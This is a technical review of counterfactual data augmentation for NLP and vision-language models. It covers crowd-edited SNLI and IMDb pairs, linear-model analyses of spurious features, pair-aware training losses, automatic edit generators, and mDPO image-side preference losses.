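The hypothesis-only model scored 15.4% on pairs with edited premises, about as expected. Each hypothesis appears twice in these pairs, with the two labels it did not have originally, and the model must give the same answer both times because it cannot see the premise. It gets exactly one of the two right if it was wrong about the original pair, and neither if it was right. The model was wrong on 31% of the original pairs, so its expected score is half that, or 15.5%.

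The blind model's accuracy on original pairs fell to 44.0% when it was retrained on the originals and all their variants. Three of the five versions of each pair share one hypothesis but have three different labels, so a blind model gets conflicting feedback about that hypothesis. The retrained model's accuracy was still above the 34.7% that comes from always choosing the most common label. Kaushik and colleagues attribute most of this advantage to the original pairs, because a blind model trained only on the edited pairs scored 32.4%.

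BERT saw both sentences, and its results also depended on which one the workers had edited:

| Training pairs | Original | Edited premise | Edited hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,670 originals | 72.2 | 39.7 | 59.5 |
| 3,300 with edited premises | 50.6 | 66.3 | 50.1 |
| 3,300 with edited hypotheses | 71.9 | 47.4 | 67.0 |
| All of these, 8,300 | 73.5 | 64.6 | 69.6 |
| 8,300 originals | 77.8 | 44.6 | 66.1 |
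| 500,000 originals | 90.4 | 54.3 | 74.3 |

Models trained on the 8,300 mixed pairs scored ten points higher on edited premises than models trained on 500,000 original pairs, but much lower on ordinary pairs. Training on one type of edit helped little or hurt on the other. Training on edited hypotheses raised the score on edited premises from 39.7% to 47.4%, far below the 66.3% from training on edited premises directly. Training on edited premises lowered the score on edited hypotheses from 59.5% to 50.1%. Later tests on the same data found more failures like these.

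### A linear model and a test with noise

Kaushik and colleagues tried in 2020 to explain why the paired data helped on other kinds of text. They began with a model of four numerical variables:

$$x_1 = bz + u_1, \qquad x_2 = cz + u_2, \qquad y = ax_1 + u_y$$

Here $y$ is the label, $x_1$ is the feature that determines it (such as the reviewer's expressions of opinion), and $x_2$ is a spurious feature such as genre. The hidden variable $z$ influences both features, which makes them correlated. The constants $a$, $b$ and $c$ set the strength of each link, and the $u$ terms are independent random variation. Although the features are correlated, linear regression on perfect measurements of both gives $x_1$ the weight $a$ and $x_2$ the weight zero.

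The trouble starts when the measurement of $x_1$ is noisy. If the constants and the variances of $z$ and the $u$ terms are all 1, and the noise has variance $s$, the paper's formulas reduce to

$$\beta_1 = \frac{3}{3 + 2s}, \qquad \beta_2 = \frac{s}{3 + 2s}$$

where $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ are the weights on the two features. With no noise they are 1 and 0. At $s = 3$ both are one third, because the spurious feature helps the regression guess what it cannot measure well. Words on a page aren't noisy, but Kaushik and colleagues argue that a network's imperfect representation of them has a similar effect. Editing amounts to setting $x_1$ by hand. This cuts its link to $z$, so $x_2$ no longer carries any information about the label and gets zero weight however noisy the measurement is.

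They also analyzed a version in which the label determines the text, as when a reviewer's opinion determines the words. In this version, the spurious feature gets some weight even without noise, and editing again removes that weight.

The model suggests an experiment. If the words that workers edited behave like $x_1$, replacing them with random words in the training reviews should push a classifier toward spurious features and hurt it most on other kinds of text. Replacing the unedited words should lower accuracy on film reviews but do less harm elsewhere, or even help. The researchers did this with the 1,707 original training reviews, replacing between 10% and 100% of the words in one group or the other. These are the results at 100%:

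| Model and test set | No noise | Edited words replaced | Unedited words replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVM, film reviews | 87.8 | 76.7 | 78.0 |
| SVM, Yelp | 79.9 | 51.5 | 81.4 |
| SVM, Amazon | 73.2 | 46.5 | 76.9 |
| BERT, film reviews | 87.4 | 69.0 | 71.3 |
| BERT, Yelp | 83.7 | 52.3 | 70.1 |
| BERT, Amazon | 76.2 | 56.1 | 61.8 |

The SVM fits both predictions. When noise replaced the edited words in the workers' rewrites, its accuracy fell from 51.8% to 17.1%. This is far below chance, as one would expect if the remaining clues point to the wrong label. BERT fits them less well. Its scores on Yelp and Amazon rose by one to three points when noise replaced 10–30% of the unedited words, but fell well below the starting point when noise replaced all of them.

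For SNLI, the researchers used words that people had highlighted as reasons for the label. Replacing all of these words with noise cut BERT's accuracy on a different dataset of sentence pairs from 75.6% to 53.3%, while replacing all the other words cut it to 70.8%.

For comparison, Kaushik and colleagues let a neural network choose the important words by its attention weights, which measure how much each word contributes to the network's summary of the text. The pattern disappeared, and the SVM's accuracy on Yelp fell to 75.9% with noise in the chosen words and 74.4% with noise in the rest. People had evidently marked something that the attention weights didn't capture. But the results don't establish the causal model, and Kaushik and colleagues call their analysis speculative. Words of praise and blame are useful in any kind of review, and that alone would produce much the same pattern.

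They also tested whether software could replace the workers, using four programs of the time that reversed the sentiment of a text. The programs' rewrites helped less than the human ones. BERT reached 78.4% on Amazon reviews when trained with rewrites from the best program, compared with 83.3% with human edits and 80.0% with extra originals. Automatic editing has since become more useful. In *Constraint-Aware Counterfactual Editing for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026), which deals with opinions about one aspect of a product or service, adding automatically generated and checked edits to the training data raised accuracy on counterfactual test pairs from 62.8% to 74.6%, and ordinary accuracy from 87.2% to 88.4%.

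### Training on the difference within a pair

In all these experiments the rewrites were simply extra examples, shuffled in with the rest, and the training procedure had no record of which texts belonged together. Teney, Abbasnedjad and van den Hengel (2020), in *Learning What Makes a Difference from Counterfactual Examples and Gradient Supervision*, used that record. Their method looks at the model's gradient, which is the direction in which a small change to the input would raise the output fastest. For a negative review $x_i$ and its positive rewrite $x_j$, both represented as lists of numbers, the gradient $g_i$ at $x_i$ should point toward $x_j$. An additional loss measures how far it misses:

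$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GS}} = 1 - \frac{g_i \cdot (x_j - x_i)}{\lVert g_i \rVert \, \lVert x_j - x_i \rVert}$$

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two directions, so the loss is zero when the directions match. Training minimizes the ordinary loss plus $\lambda$ times this loss, where $\lambda$ is a constant.

A small example shows what the extra loss adds. Two numbers represent each review, its tone (−1 or 1) and its genre (1 for romance). A negative romance review is (−1, 1) and its rewrite is (1, 1). One model outputs the tone, and another outputs tone plus genre minus 1. Both give −1 for the original and 1 for the rewrite, so the ordinary loss on this pair is the same for both models. But the two reviews differ only in tone. The first model's gradient points exactly in the tone direction, so its extra loss is zero. The second model's gradient also has a genre component,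 so its extra loss is 0.29.

On the edited film reviews, gradient supervision raised a simple classifier's accuracy from 88.7% to 91.2%, and its accuracy on Twitter posts from 63.1% to 65.4%. Accuracy dropped to about 50% when Teney and colleagues paired reviews at random instead of with their own rewrites. With sentence pairs, adding the edited examples as ordinary training data had reduced accuracy on a different dataset from 46.0% to 42.4%, and gradient supervision raised it to 46.8%. The method also gained one or two points on photographs from which software had removed an object.

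*PairCFR* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) starts from a drawback of pairing each original text with its edited twin. Suppose a model's score is $w_r x_r + w_c x_c$, where $x_r$ represents the words the editor revised, $x_c$ represents the unchanged context, and $w_r$ and $w_c$ are their weights. The context adds the same amount to both twins' scores, so only $w_r$ can separate them, and training puts most of the weight there. This helps when the context is a film's genre, but does harm when it is the "not" in "This movie is not that good" or the question marks in a sarcastic question.

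Their remedy is a contrastive loss, which pulls the model's internal representations of texts with the same label together and pushes those with different labels apart. For a text $i$ it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CL}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{p}\left[\ln \frac{e^{s_{ip}/\tau}}{e^{s_{ip}/\tau} + \sum_{n} e^{s_{in}/\tau}}\right]$$

Here $p$ ranges over texts with the same label as $i$, $n$ ranges over texts with a different label, $s$ is the cosine similarity of two representations, and the constant $\tau$ controls how sharply the loss separates them. PairCFR puts each text in the same batch as its edited version, which is one of the texts $n$ that the loss pushes away. The other texts $n$ differ from the original in many words, so the model also has to use the context. PairCFR trains on a weighted average of this loss and the ordinary loss.

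Qiu and colleagues compared the methods on the crowd-edited data, using the same amount of training text for each. The scores are average accuracies on four other sets of opinion texts and five other sets of sentence pairs. RoBERTa is a later variant of BERT.

| Training method | BERT, opinions | BERT, sentence pairs | RoBERTa, opinions | RoBERTa, sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals only | 85.42 | 52.41 | 87.14 | 64.65 |
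| Originals and edits | 86.34 | 52.69 | 87.65 | 63.82 |
| With gradient supervision | 86.61 | 54.20 | 88.15 | 65.06 |
| PairCFR | 87.66 | 55.59 | 89.87 | 66.78 |

Simply adding the edits to the training data improved BERT by less than one point and made RoBERTa slightly worse on sentence pairs. PairCFR scored highest in all four columns, one to two points above gradient supervision. Gradient supervision was less reliable, and with two other pretrained models its average on opinion texts was lower than that of simple augmentation.

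Using more edits per original also improved results. With PairCFR's losses, T5 averaged 58.6% on the other datasets when trained with one edited variant of each sentence pair and 64.5% with all four, while 20,000 unedited pairs gave 61.2%. The extra variants added both variety and quantity, so the comparison doesn't show which helped. PairCFR didn't always beat training on the originals alone. On a test set called Negation, BERT scored 41.0% after training on originals, 35.4% after training on originals and edits, and 39.2% with PairCFR.

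## Transfer to kinds of edit absent from training

Whether edited examples are worth collecting depends on what a model would learn from the same number of ordinary examples. Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, made that comparison with the crowd-edited sentence pairs. They trained RoBERTa on three sets: 1,700 original SNLI pairs with all their edits (8,300 pairs in total), 8,300 unedited SNLI pairs, and the 1,700 originals alone. They tested it on MNLI, which has the same three labels as SNLI but draws its premises from ten sources of text instead of scene descriptions.

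Models trained on the edited set did no better on MNLI than models trained on the same number of unedited examples. They did better than models trained on the 1,700 originals alone, so the edits helped. Huang and colleagues suspect that the edits helped mainly by adding more varied text. The edited set contains 42,500 distinct four-word sequences, about twice as many as the originals alone and about 70% as many as the 60,200 in the unedited set. The ratio is similar for sequences of two and three words. A minimal edit repeats most of the original, so it adds little new language.

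Training with edits hurt performance on a test that adds "and false is not true" to every hypothesis, which leaves the correct label unchanged. The model trained with edits did worse than both of the others, including the one that had a fifth as much data. The edits in its training data had all changed the answer, and it responded too strongly to one that didn't. Qiu and colleagues later found a similar drop on negation with BERT.

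### The price of an edit

Edited data could still be better value if an edit costs less than a new example. In *More Bang for Your Buck*, Khashabi, Khot and Sabharwal (2020) calculated how much less an edit costs. They paid crowd workers to flip the answers to BoolQ's yes-or-no questions by adding or removing at most four words, without changing the passage. They built a set of 17,000 questions from 4,000 originals.

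Let a new question cost 1 and an edit cost $r$. If each original comes with $c - 1$ edits, the number of such clusters $C$ that a budget $b$ can buy follows from

$$b = (1 + (c - 1)\,r)\,C$$

With three edits per original, a budget of 1,500 buys 375 clusters, or 1,500 questions, when $r = 1$. The same budget buys about 2,140 questions when $r = 0.6$ and 3,000 when $r = 1/3$.

When edits cost as much as new questions, the number of edits per original made no difference on two of the three test sets. Edits became the better choice when they cost at most 60% as much as new questions. When they cost a third as much, Khashabi and colleagues estimate a gain of about 10% on the expert-written BoolQ contrast set and 5% on MultiRC, a different reading dataset. The MultiRC test had only 260 questions, so the gain there is about 13 questions.

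The one-third ratio is partly a guess. Khashabi and colleagues paid 20 cents per edited question and assumed that a new one would cost 60 cents. Huang and colleagues cite another crowdsourcing study in which workers took about as long to edit an example as to write one. That would put $r$ close to 1 and leave no clear reason to collect edits for training.

### Why unedited features can look spurious

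In *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, Joshi and He (2021) proposed an explanation for these mixed results. Suppose the premise describes a lady next to her two children, who are eating a pizza. The hypothesis "The two children near the lady are eating something" is true. An editor can make it false by changing "eating" to "drinking" or "two" to "three". If every editor changes the verb, "two" appears equally often in true and false hypotheses, and a model learns that it carries no information. The same balancing stopped "horror" from predicting a bad review, but "two", unlike "horror", can determine the correct label.

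A linear model makes the argument exact. The label $y$ is 1 or −1 with equal probability. Each example has robust features $x_r$, whose relation to the label is the same everywhere, and spurious features $x_s$, whose relation to the label can change at test time. Both are lists of numbers drawn from normal distributions:

$$x_r \mid y \sim \mathcal{N}(y\mu_r, I), \qquad x_s \mid y \sim \mathcal{N}(y\mu_s, I)$$

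The vectors $\mu_r$ and $\mu_s$ are the average features of an example with the label 1, and $I$ means that each feature varies independently around its average with variance 1. Joshi and He set the lengths of both vectors to 1, so the two groups are equally informative during training. The model predicts $y$ with the score $w^\top x$, and least squares chooses the weights $w$ by solving

$$\mathbb{E}[xx^\top]\,w = \mathbb{E}[xy]$$

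Without edits, $\mathbb{E}[xy]$ is $\mu = (\mu_r, \mu_s)$ and $\mathbb{E}[xx^\top]$ is $I + \mu\mu^\top$, so the solution is $w = \mu/3$, which relies on the spurious features as much as on the robust ones. A model that used only the robust features would have the weights $(\mu_r/2,\ 0)$.

Counterfactual augmentation adds an edited copy of every example. The edit reverses the label and shifts the robust features by $-2y\mu_r$, the new label's average minus the old label's. It leaves the spurious features unchanged. In the combined data, each value of $x_s$ therefore appears once with each label, so $\mathbb{E}[x_s y] = 0$. The correlation between $x_s$ and $x_r$ cancels in the same way. Least squares then gives exactly the ideal weights $(\mu_r/2,\ 0)$, although no features were labeled as spurious.

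The derivation assumes that the editor changes all the robust features. Split them into $x_1$, which the editor changes, and $x_2$, which the editor leaves alone, with averages $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$. Now $x_2$ also appears once with each label and gets zero weight, just like $x_s$. The weights become

$$w = \left(\frac{\mu_1}{1+a},\ 0,\ 0\right), \qquad a = \lVert \mu_1 \rVert^2$$

Since $\mu_r$ has length 1, $a$ is the share of the robust signal that the edits cover.

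To see when partial edits do more harm than good, compare each model with the ideal one on test data in which the spurious features have no relation to the label. The error is the mean squared difference between the two scores, which is 1/6 for the model trained without edits. For partial edits, let $u = \mu_1^\top x_1$ and $v = \mu_2^\top x_2$. The ideal score is $(u+v)/2$ and the model's score is $u/(1+a)$. The averages needed are $\mathbb{E}[(u+v)^2] = 2$, $\mathbb{E}[u^2] = a + a^2$ and $\mathbb{E}[uv] = a(1-a)$, which give

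$$\ell = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{2a}{1+a} + \frac{a}{1+a} = \frac{1-a}{2(1+a)}$$

This exceeds 1/6 when $a$ is below 0.5, so partial edits are worse than none if they cover less than half of the robust signal.

Joshi and He give a higher threshold, $(1+\sqrt{13})/6$, or about 0.767. Their proof drops a term by setting the average of $uv$ to zero, although $u$ and $v$ are correlated because both follow the label. Including that term lowers the threshold to 0.5. Their argument still holds, but partial edits do harm over a narrower range than the published threshold implies.

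Accuracy gives the same threshold. The table shows how often the sign of each model's score matches the label.

| Training data | Spurious features as in training | Unrelated to the label | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | 92.1% | 76.0% | 50.0% |
| Edits cover a quarter of the signal | 69.1% | 69.1% | 69.1% |
| Edits cover half | 76.0% | 76.0% | 76.0% |
| Edits cover three quarters | 80.7% | 80.7% | 80.7% |
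| Edits cover all of it | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% |

The table also shows why experiments on edited data can disagree. Whether narrow edits help depends on how badly the spurious features fail in the new setting, which varies between test sets.

In practice, editors don't all change the same feature. If half of them change only $x_1$ and the other half only $x_2$, each of these features keeps half of its original correlation with the label, while the spurious features keep none. So the model predicts that more varied edits should help, even if the number of edits stays the same.

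### Training on one edit type and testing on another

To test the prediction on the crowd-edited data, Joshi and He used linguistic rules to sort the edits into types. Replacing single words, inserting words and replacing short phrases made up 84% of the SNLI examples they could sort, while negation made up only 3%. They trained RoBERTa on one type at a time, using 700 original pairs and their 700 edits, and tested it on every type. For comparison, they also trained it on 1,400 ordinary SNLI pairs. The scores are percentages, averaged over five runs.

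| Training edits | Word replaced | Insertion | Phrase replaced | Number changed | Negation | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary pairs) | 75.2 | 74.9 | 76.8 | 74.4 | 69.3 | 65.8 |
| Word replaced | 79.7 | 68.6 | 71.5 | 69.9 | 66.0 | 61.8 |
| Insertion | 67.8 | 79.3 | 70.5 | 66.3 | 55.0 | 69.8 |
| Phrase replaced | 77.1 | 76.4 | 75.3 | 71.3 | 66.8 | 70.2 |

Training on insertions raised accuracy on insertions by 4.4 points but lowered it on negation by 14.3. Training on replaced words improved accuracy on that type but reduced it on the other five. Training on replaced phrases transferred better, probably because the category is broad enough to include many changes that resemble the other types. Training on insertions also helped on deletions, as one would expect, since a deletion is an insertion when the pair is read in the opposite order.

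The negation test had only 80 examples, so a drop of 14.3 points is about 11 answers. The choice of training examples also affected the results. Joshi and He repeated the experiment with five different samples of training data and reported the results in an appendix. The next table shows how much accuracy with each edit type differed from the ordinary-data average in those repeats.

| Training edits | Word replaced | Insertion | Phrase replaced | Number changed | Negation | Deletion |
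|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word replaced | +6.8 | +2.7 | +1.1 | +3.3 | +2.0 | +3.4 |
| Insertion | −4.0 | +7.6 | −2.1 | −1.0 | −9.0 | +5.2 |
| Phrase replaced | +2.2 | +5.2 | +1.6 | +1.7 | +0.5 | +6.8 |

Training on replaced words or phrases no longer lowers accuracy on other types of edit. Only training on insertions still does, most of all on negation. This may be because an inserted detail, like "tall" in "The tall man is digging the ground", often leaves a hypothesis neither implied nor contradicted. A model could learn to treat any added word that way, which would be wrong when the added word is "not". The better-supported conclusion is that training on one type of edit helps most on that type, and that only some types make a model worse at others.

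The BoolQ results are more favorable. Each BoolQ training set had 9,427 questions, 683 of them edited, because RoBERTa did no better than guessing when it trained only on edited questions and their originals.

| Training edits | Word replaced | Negation | Phrase replaced | Number changed | Insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary questions) | 65.8 | 62.6 | 69.0 | 61.0 | 57.1 |
| Word replaced | 77.4 | 64.3 | 80.8 | 70.8 | 66.8 |
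| Negation | 63.2 | 72.9 | 66.7 | 61.8 | 65.4 |
| Phrase replaced | 72.3 | 64.9 | 75.6 | 70.0 | 64.9 |

Training on replaced words improved accuracy on every type of edit, and it helped with replaced phrases more than training on replaced phrases did. Negation differed from the other types in both datasets. Training on replaced words or phrases raised accuracy on negated questions by at most 2.3 points. Training on negation raised it by 10.3 points but slightly lowered accuracy on replaced words and phrases.

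Including a large share of ordinary examples protects a model from the side effects of training on edits, but it also weakens what the edits teach. Joshi and He also trained models on 7,000 sentence pairs, of which only 10% were edits. The model trained with insertions scored 77.3% on negation, the same as the model trained without edits, but its advantage on insertions shrank from 4.4 points to less than one.

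### Variety, quantity and pretraining

If missing edit types are the problem, adding types should improve results on new datasets. Joshi and He started with insertions alone and added one type at a time, keeping the total at 1,400 examples. Accuracy on MNLI rose as the number of types grew.

Collecting more edits from the same workers did not have this effect. With fewer than about 2,000 examples, training on edited SNLI data gave better results on MNLI than training on ordinary data. Beyond that, further edits helped less and ordinary data gave better results. On reading questions, the two were about equal at 1,000 examples, and further edits then lowered the score on MultiRC. This is probably because new ordinary examples keep introducing new ways for a label to depend on the text, while workers keep making the same kinds of edit.

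The benefit also shrank with a better pretrained model:

| Model | Ordinary SNLI pairs | Edited data |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 59.7 | 60.2 |
| RoBERTa | 73.8 | 70.0 |

These are accuracies on MNLI. BERT's gain of half a point is within the variation between runs, but RoBERTa's loss of 3.8 points is not. RoBERTa was pretrained on more text than BERT, and Joshi and He suggest that it could already learn rare but useful features from the ordinary pairs, so edits that covered only some of those features would add little.

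### New clues in the edited words

A pair removes the clues in words the editor left alone, but it can create clues in the words the editor changed. Suppose 20 original hypotheses contain "not" and 12 of them contradict their premise. Editors then insert "not" into 80 other hypotheses to turn them into contradictions. Of the 100 hypotheses with "not", 92 are now contradictions, so a model can usually predict the label from that word without using the premise.

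Joshi and He found this pattern in the crowd-edited data. Contradiction was already the most common label for SNLI hypotheses with a negation word, and the edits raised its share. Models trained on the edited data relied more on negation words to predict contradiction. Their accuracy on MNLI pairs that contain a negation word but are not contradictions was 55.7%, compared with 63.3% after training on ordinary pairs. On the test that adds "and false is not true", accuracy fell from 57.5% to 49.6%, which agrees with Huang and colleagues' result.

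The edits also strengthened another clue, word overlap. When more than 90% of a hypothesis's words appear in the premise, the premise usually implies the hypothesis. The HANS test set checks whether models rely on this overlap. Models trained on either kind of data scored below 10% on the HANS pairs in which the premise does not imply the hypothesis, so the test was too hard to show whether the edits increased that reliance.

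### Wider edits written by machines

Software can generate types of edit that workers don't write. Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues (2021), in *Polyjuice*, trained GPT-2, an early language model, on pairs of similar sentences so that a user could choose the type of edit and where in the sentence to make it. *Improving Classifier Robustness through Active Generation of Pairwise Counterfactuals* (2023) used eight of Polyjuice's edit types, including negation, changed quantities and shuffled phrases. Joshi and He's sorting rules also came from Polyjuice. The method saves people from writing the edits, but they can't choose the new label and, as *AutoCAD* (2022) points out, still have to label each result.

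Later systems edited text to give it a particular label. *CORE* (Dixit, Paranjape and colleagues, 2022) used GPT-3 as the editor. It first trained a search model on human edits to place each review close to its edited version, which has the opposite verdict, and far from its paraphrases, which have the same one. For each new review, the search model searched about 8 million sentences for ones with a related subject and the opposite opinion. GPT-3 then received the review, a list of words from those sentences and the instructions that Kaushik and colleagues had given their workers.

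The added words changed the kind of edit GPT-3 made. Asked to contradict "My taxes are $135", it wrote "My taxes are not $135" without the added words and "My taxes are probably over $135" with them. Across the sentence pairs, the share of edits that relied on negation fell from 15% to 7%, and the share that fitted none of the Polyjuice types rose from 37% to 49%.

The next table shows the effect on a classifier trained on the full set of IMDb film reviews and 1,700 additional texts. The last two columns are for test sets of edited reviews.

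| Added texts | Twitter | SST-2 (film reviews) | Yelp | Expert edits | Crowd edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.3 | 84.6 | 90.0 | 81.4 | 83.8 |
| Ordinary Amazon reviews | 69.7 | 73.2 | 84.5 | 82.2 | 84.4 |
| Human edits | 75.8 | 88.2 | 91.3 | 86.7 | 88.5 |
| GPT-3 edits without search | 75.9 | 88.4 | 92.3 | 83.4 | 86.2 |
| CORE edits | 78.1 | 90.8 | 92.0 | 84.6 | 86.4 |

CORE did best on Twitter and SST-2, and human edits did best on the two human-written tests. Each source of edits apparently prepares a model best for similar edits. Yelp is a weaker test than it looks, because the texts CORE searched included Yelp reviews.

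The difference between narrow and varied edits was larger on sentence pairs. Adding 9,500 of GPT-3's unaided edits to the MNLI training data lowered accuracy on HANS from 68.2% to 64.4%, while adding the same number of CORE edits raised it to 72.6%. CORE edits helped less elsewhere, adding 0.5 points on SNLI and nothing on QNLI, another sentence-pair dataset.

CORE achieved this even though about 40% of its edits did not have the intended label, based on a check of 100 edits for each task. The variety of the edits may have made up for the errors, or the much larger body of ordinary training data may have limited the damage. Dixit and colleagues also showed the search results to some crowd workers, who wrote edits that overlapped less with the original text than those of workers who did not see the results.

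Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *DISCO*, put more effort into filtering. Their program divided each premise into phrases, blanked out one phrase at a time and asked GPT-3 to fill the gap so that the hypothesis would get a new label. The hypothesis stayed the same, so in the terms used here the edit changed the evidence and not the question. Simple rules then threw out edits that relied on common negation words or that made the two sentences overlap too much, the two clues that Joshi and He had found in the human data. A second model, already trained on the task, checked the rest by measuring how much the edit raised the probability of the new label $l'$:

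$$\Delta_{l'} = p(l' \mid P', H) - p(l' \mid P, H)$$

In a sample of 510, human judges agreed with the new label for 83.1% of the DISCO edits, which GPT-3 wrote, and 82.6% of the crowd workers' edits. GPT-3 did worse than the workers (78.5% against 86.4%) when the original premise implied the hypothesis and the edited premise had to contradict it. The workers could make this change by simply adding "not".

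Chen and colleagues report that training on 75,000 of these edits raised scores on robustness tests by about six points and on other datasets by about two. But the filter keeps only edits whose effect the checking model already recognizes, so any type of edit that this model gets wrong will be missing from the training data.

Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022), in *NeuroCounterfactuals*, gave up minimal edits. Their system kept a review's nouns and noun phrases, such as "movie" and "plot devices", and a version of GPT-2 trained on text with the opposite opinion wrote a new sentence around them. For example, it changed the end of a game review from "I can't wait to buy it for PS2" to "i can't recommend it for ps2 or xbox". Models trained on these looser rewrites did better on Amazon, Twitter and Yelp texts than models trained on two earlier kinds of automatic minimal edit. They also beat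 models trained on the crowd workers' edits in most of these tests. As in the CORE experiments, however, the crowd workers' edits gave better results on tests that people had written. Howard and colleagues found that rewrites still needed to stay fairly close to the original to be useful. This fits the cancellation argument, since a rewrite that shares little with its original has few features to cancel.

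All of these experiments trained models on a mix of edit types, then tested them on new datasets or on other people's edits. The gains show that training on a wider range of edits can help, but not whether a model would perform well on a type of edit left out of its training.

### Edits that leave part of the answer alone

A single edit can also contain its own control if it changes the answer to one question and preserves the answer to another. In "The battery is excellent, but the screen is dull", an editor can reverse the opinion about the battery while keeping the one about the screen. *Constraint-Aware Counterfactual Editing for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* generates edits of this kind and rejects any that alter the other opinions. Removing that check raised the share of edits that reversed the intended opinion from 92.4% to 94.1%, but lowered the share that left the others unchanged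 from 91.1% to 69.6%.

Ordinary models did worse on the edited aspect than on the others. The best of the four tested, a version of DeBERTa, correctly changed its answer about the edited aspect in 72.1% of cases and kept its answer about the others in 83.5%. Training on these edits improved robustness, but the test pairs contained the same kind of reversal, so the gain doesn't show whether the training transfers to other kinds of edit.

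Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CoCoGEC*, tested several kinds of edit on grammar correction, using a more recent language model, Qwen3-8B. The edits changed the text around a mistake but not the mistake itself. They used DISCO's method of blanking out phrases, but only on phrases without errors, and also added correct sentences before and after the faulty one. The model should make the same correction in every version, so these are answer-preserving edits.

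The main tests used the same two kinds of edit as training, altered wording and added sentences. Training raised Qwen3-8B's scores on the three test sets from 28.3 to 38.2, from 22.5 to 33.8 and from 33.3 to 54.1. The scores combine the share of the model's corrections that were right with the share of errors it found, and give more weight to the first. The gains were only 0.4 to 1.5 points on a separate set of attacks that altered words at one to five positions.

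Wang and colleagues also ran an experiment closer to Joshi and He's design, though with an older system, GECToR. Every test combined altered wording with added sentences. GECToR scored 38.4 with no extra training, 40.8 after training on altered wording alone, and 42.3 after training on added sentences alone. Training on both kinds together gave 41.3, less than added sentences alone. The score rose to 46.8 only when they kept just the 30% of edits that ranked highest on a measure meant to find the most confusing ones.

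### Edits built from a model's own mistakes

A model's errors are one guide to which edits to make. *RePair* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses the errors of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Given the query "playing chess alone", CLIP might return a picture with several players. An image editor then removes all but one player. Training moves the corrected picture closer to the query and the original picture farther away. *RePair* applies the same procedure to captions that CLIP wrongly matched to a picture. Before any editing, a language model checks that the result was a mistake and not another acceptable match.

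With 107,000 such edits, CLIP's top result was correct for 62.6% of image queries on the COCO dataset, up from 60.5%, and for 46.1% of text queries, up from 44.2%. The gain came from starting with the model's mistakes. When Liu and colleagues made the same number of edits without selecting those mistakes, the scores were 60.5% and 43.7%, no better than with no edits. Using the mistakes as wrong answers without the corrected versions gave 60.8% and 44.2%.

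The COCO-trained models were also tested on ARO, which measures finer distinctions that RePair's edits were not designed to imitate. Accuracy at matching attributes to objects rose from 62.6% to 64.8%, and accuracy on relations between objects rose from 51.6% to 53.0%. Two scores for word order rose by about two points each but stayed below 34%. NegCLIP, an earlier method that trains on captions altered by preset rules, scored slightly below the model not trained on edits on both attributes and relations.

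RePair's smaller gain on relations is consistent with its training data, where relation errors were among the rarer mistakes. Two methods that only vary the images, without making any caption wrong, scored higher than RePair on relations, at 53.7% and 54.2%, but did not improve on attributes. Mistakes collected on one dataset can also reflect patterns specific to that dataset, and Liu and colleagues leave transfer between datasets to future work.

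## Preference pairs built from edited images

Developers often use DPO to train vision-language models on preference pairs, each with an image, a question and two answers. In *mDPO*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model needs the images to learn which answer is better. They trained Bunny, a model with 3 billion parameters, on 10,000 pairs, once with the images and once without. The two versions scored about the same on MMHalBench, a test for hallucination, meaning claims about an image that the image doesn't support.

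A model can lower the DPO loss without using the evidence, as explained in the first section. Here it can do so by favoring any feature that the preferred answers tend to share, such as a certain length, a cautious tone or a more common claim.

### One answer under two images

Wang and colleagues added a loss that keeps the answer fixed and changes the image. If $m_w$ is the true image and $m_l$ is a second image that fits the answer less well, the image-side loss is

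$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{image}} = -\ln \sigma\Big(\beta\,\big(g(m_w, q, y_w) - g(m_l, q, y_w)\big)\Big)$$

Here $q$ is the question, $y_w$ is the preferred answer and $g$ is the score from the DPO loss. Any preference for $y_w$ that doesn't depend on the image cancels, so the model can lower this loss only by responding to the image.

For example, suppose a photograph shows a kitchen with a sink under the window, and a copy has the sink removed. The question is "What is under the window?" and the answer is "a sink". The reference model gives this answer a probability of 0.60 with the original photograph and 0.50 with the copy, and $\beta$ is 0.1, as in the mDPO experiments.

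| Model in training | True photo | Copy without sink | Image-side loss | Anchor loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Favors "a sink" everywhere | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.693 | 0.673 |
| Uses the photo | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.603 | 0.679 |
| Avoids "a sink" everywhere, more so for the copy | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.616 | 0.728 |

At the start, the model in training is identical to the reference model, so both scores are ln 1 = 0 and the loss is −ln σ(0) = 0.693. In the second row, both probabilities have risen by half. Both scores are ln 1.5, so their difference is still zero and the loss stays at 0.693. In the third row, the scores are ln(0.80/0.60) = 0.288 and ln(0.10/0.50) = −1.609. Their difference is 1.897, which becomes 0.190 when multiplied by $\beta$, and the loss falls to 0.603.

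In the last row, the image-side loss has fallen almost as far, even though the model is now only half as likely to give the correct answer for the true photograph. Ordinary DPO has the same problem, and Wang and colleagues saw the probability of preferred answers drop during training. They therefore added an anchor, $-\ln \sigma(\beta\, g(m_w, q, y_w) - \delta)$ with $\delta = 0$, which penalizes that drop. The full mDPO loss is the sum of the DPO loss, the image-side loss and the anchor.

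With this loss, Bunny scored 2.96 out of 6 on MMHalBench, compared with 2.28 after ordinary DPO. About half of the gain came from questions with a false premise about the picture, where the score rose from 1.50 to 4.17. Without the image-side loss, the overall score was 2.36, and without the anchor, 2.50. The tests used ordinary photographs, not cropped ones like those in training, so the benefit extended to unedited images. But on AMBER, another hallucination test, Bunny mentioned fewer of the objects present, 67.4% compared with 74.1% after ordinary DPO. LLaVA-1.5, a larger model, mentioned 52.4%, slightly more than before preference training.

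### Choosing the second image

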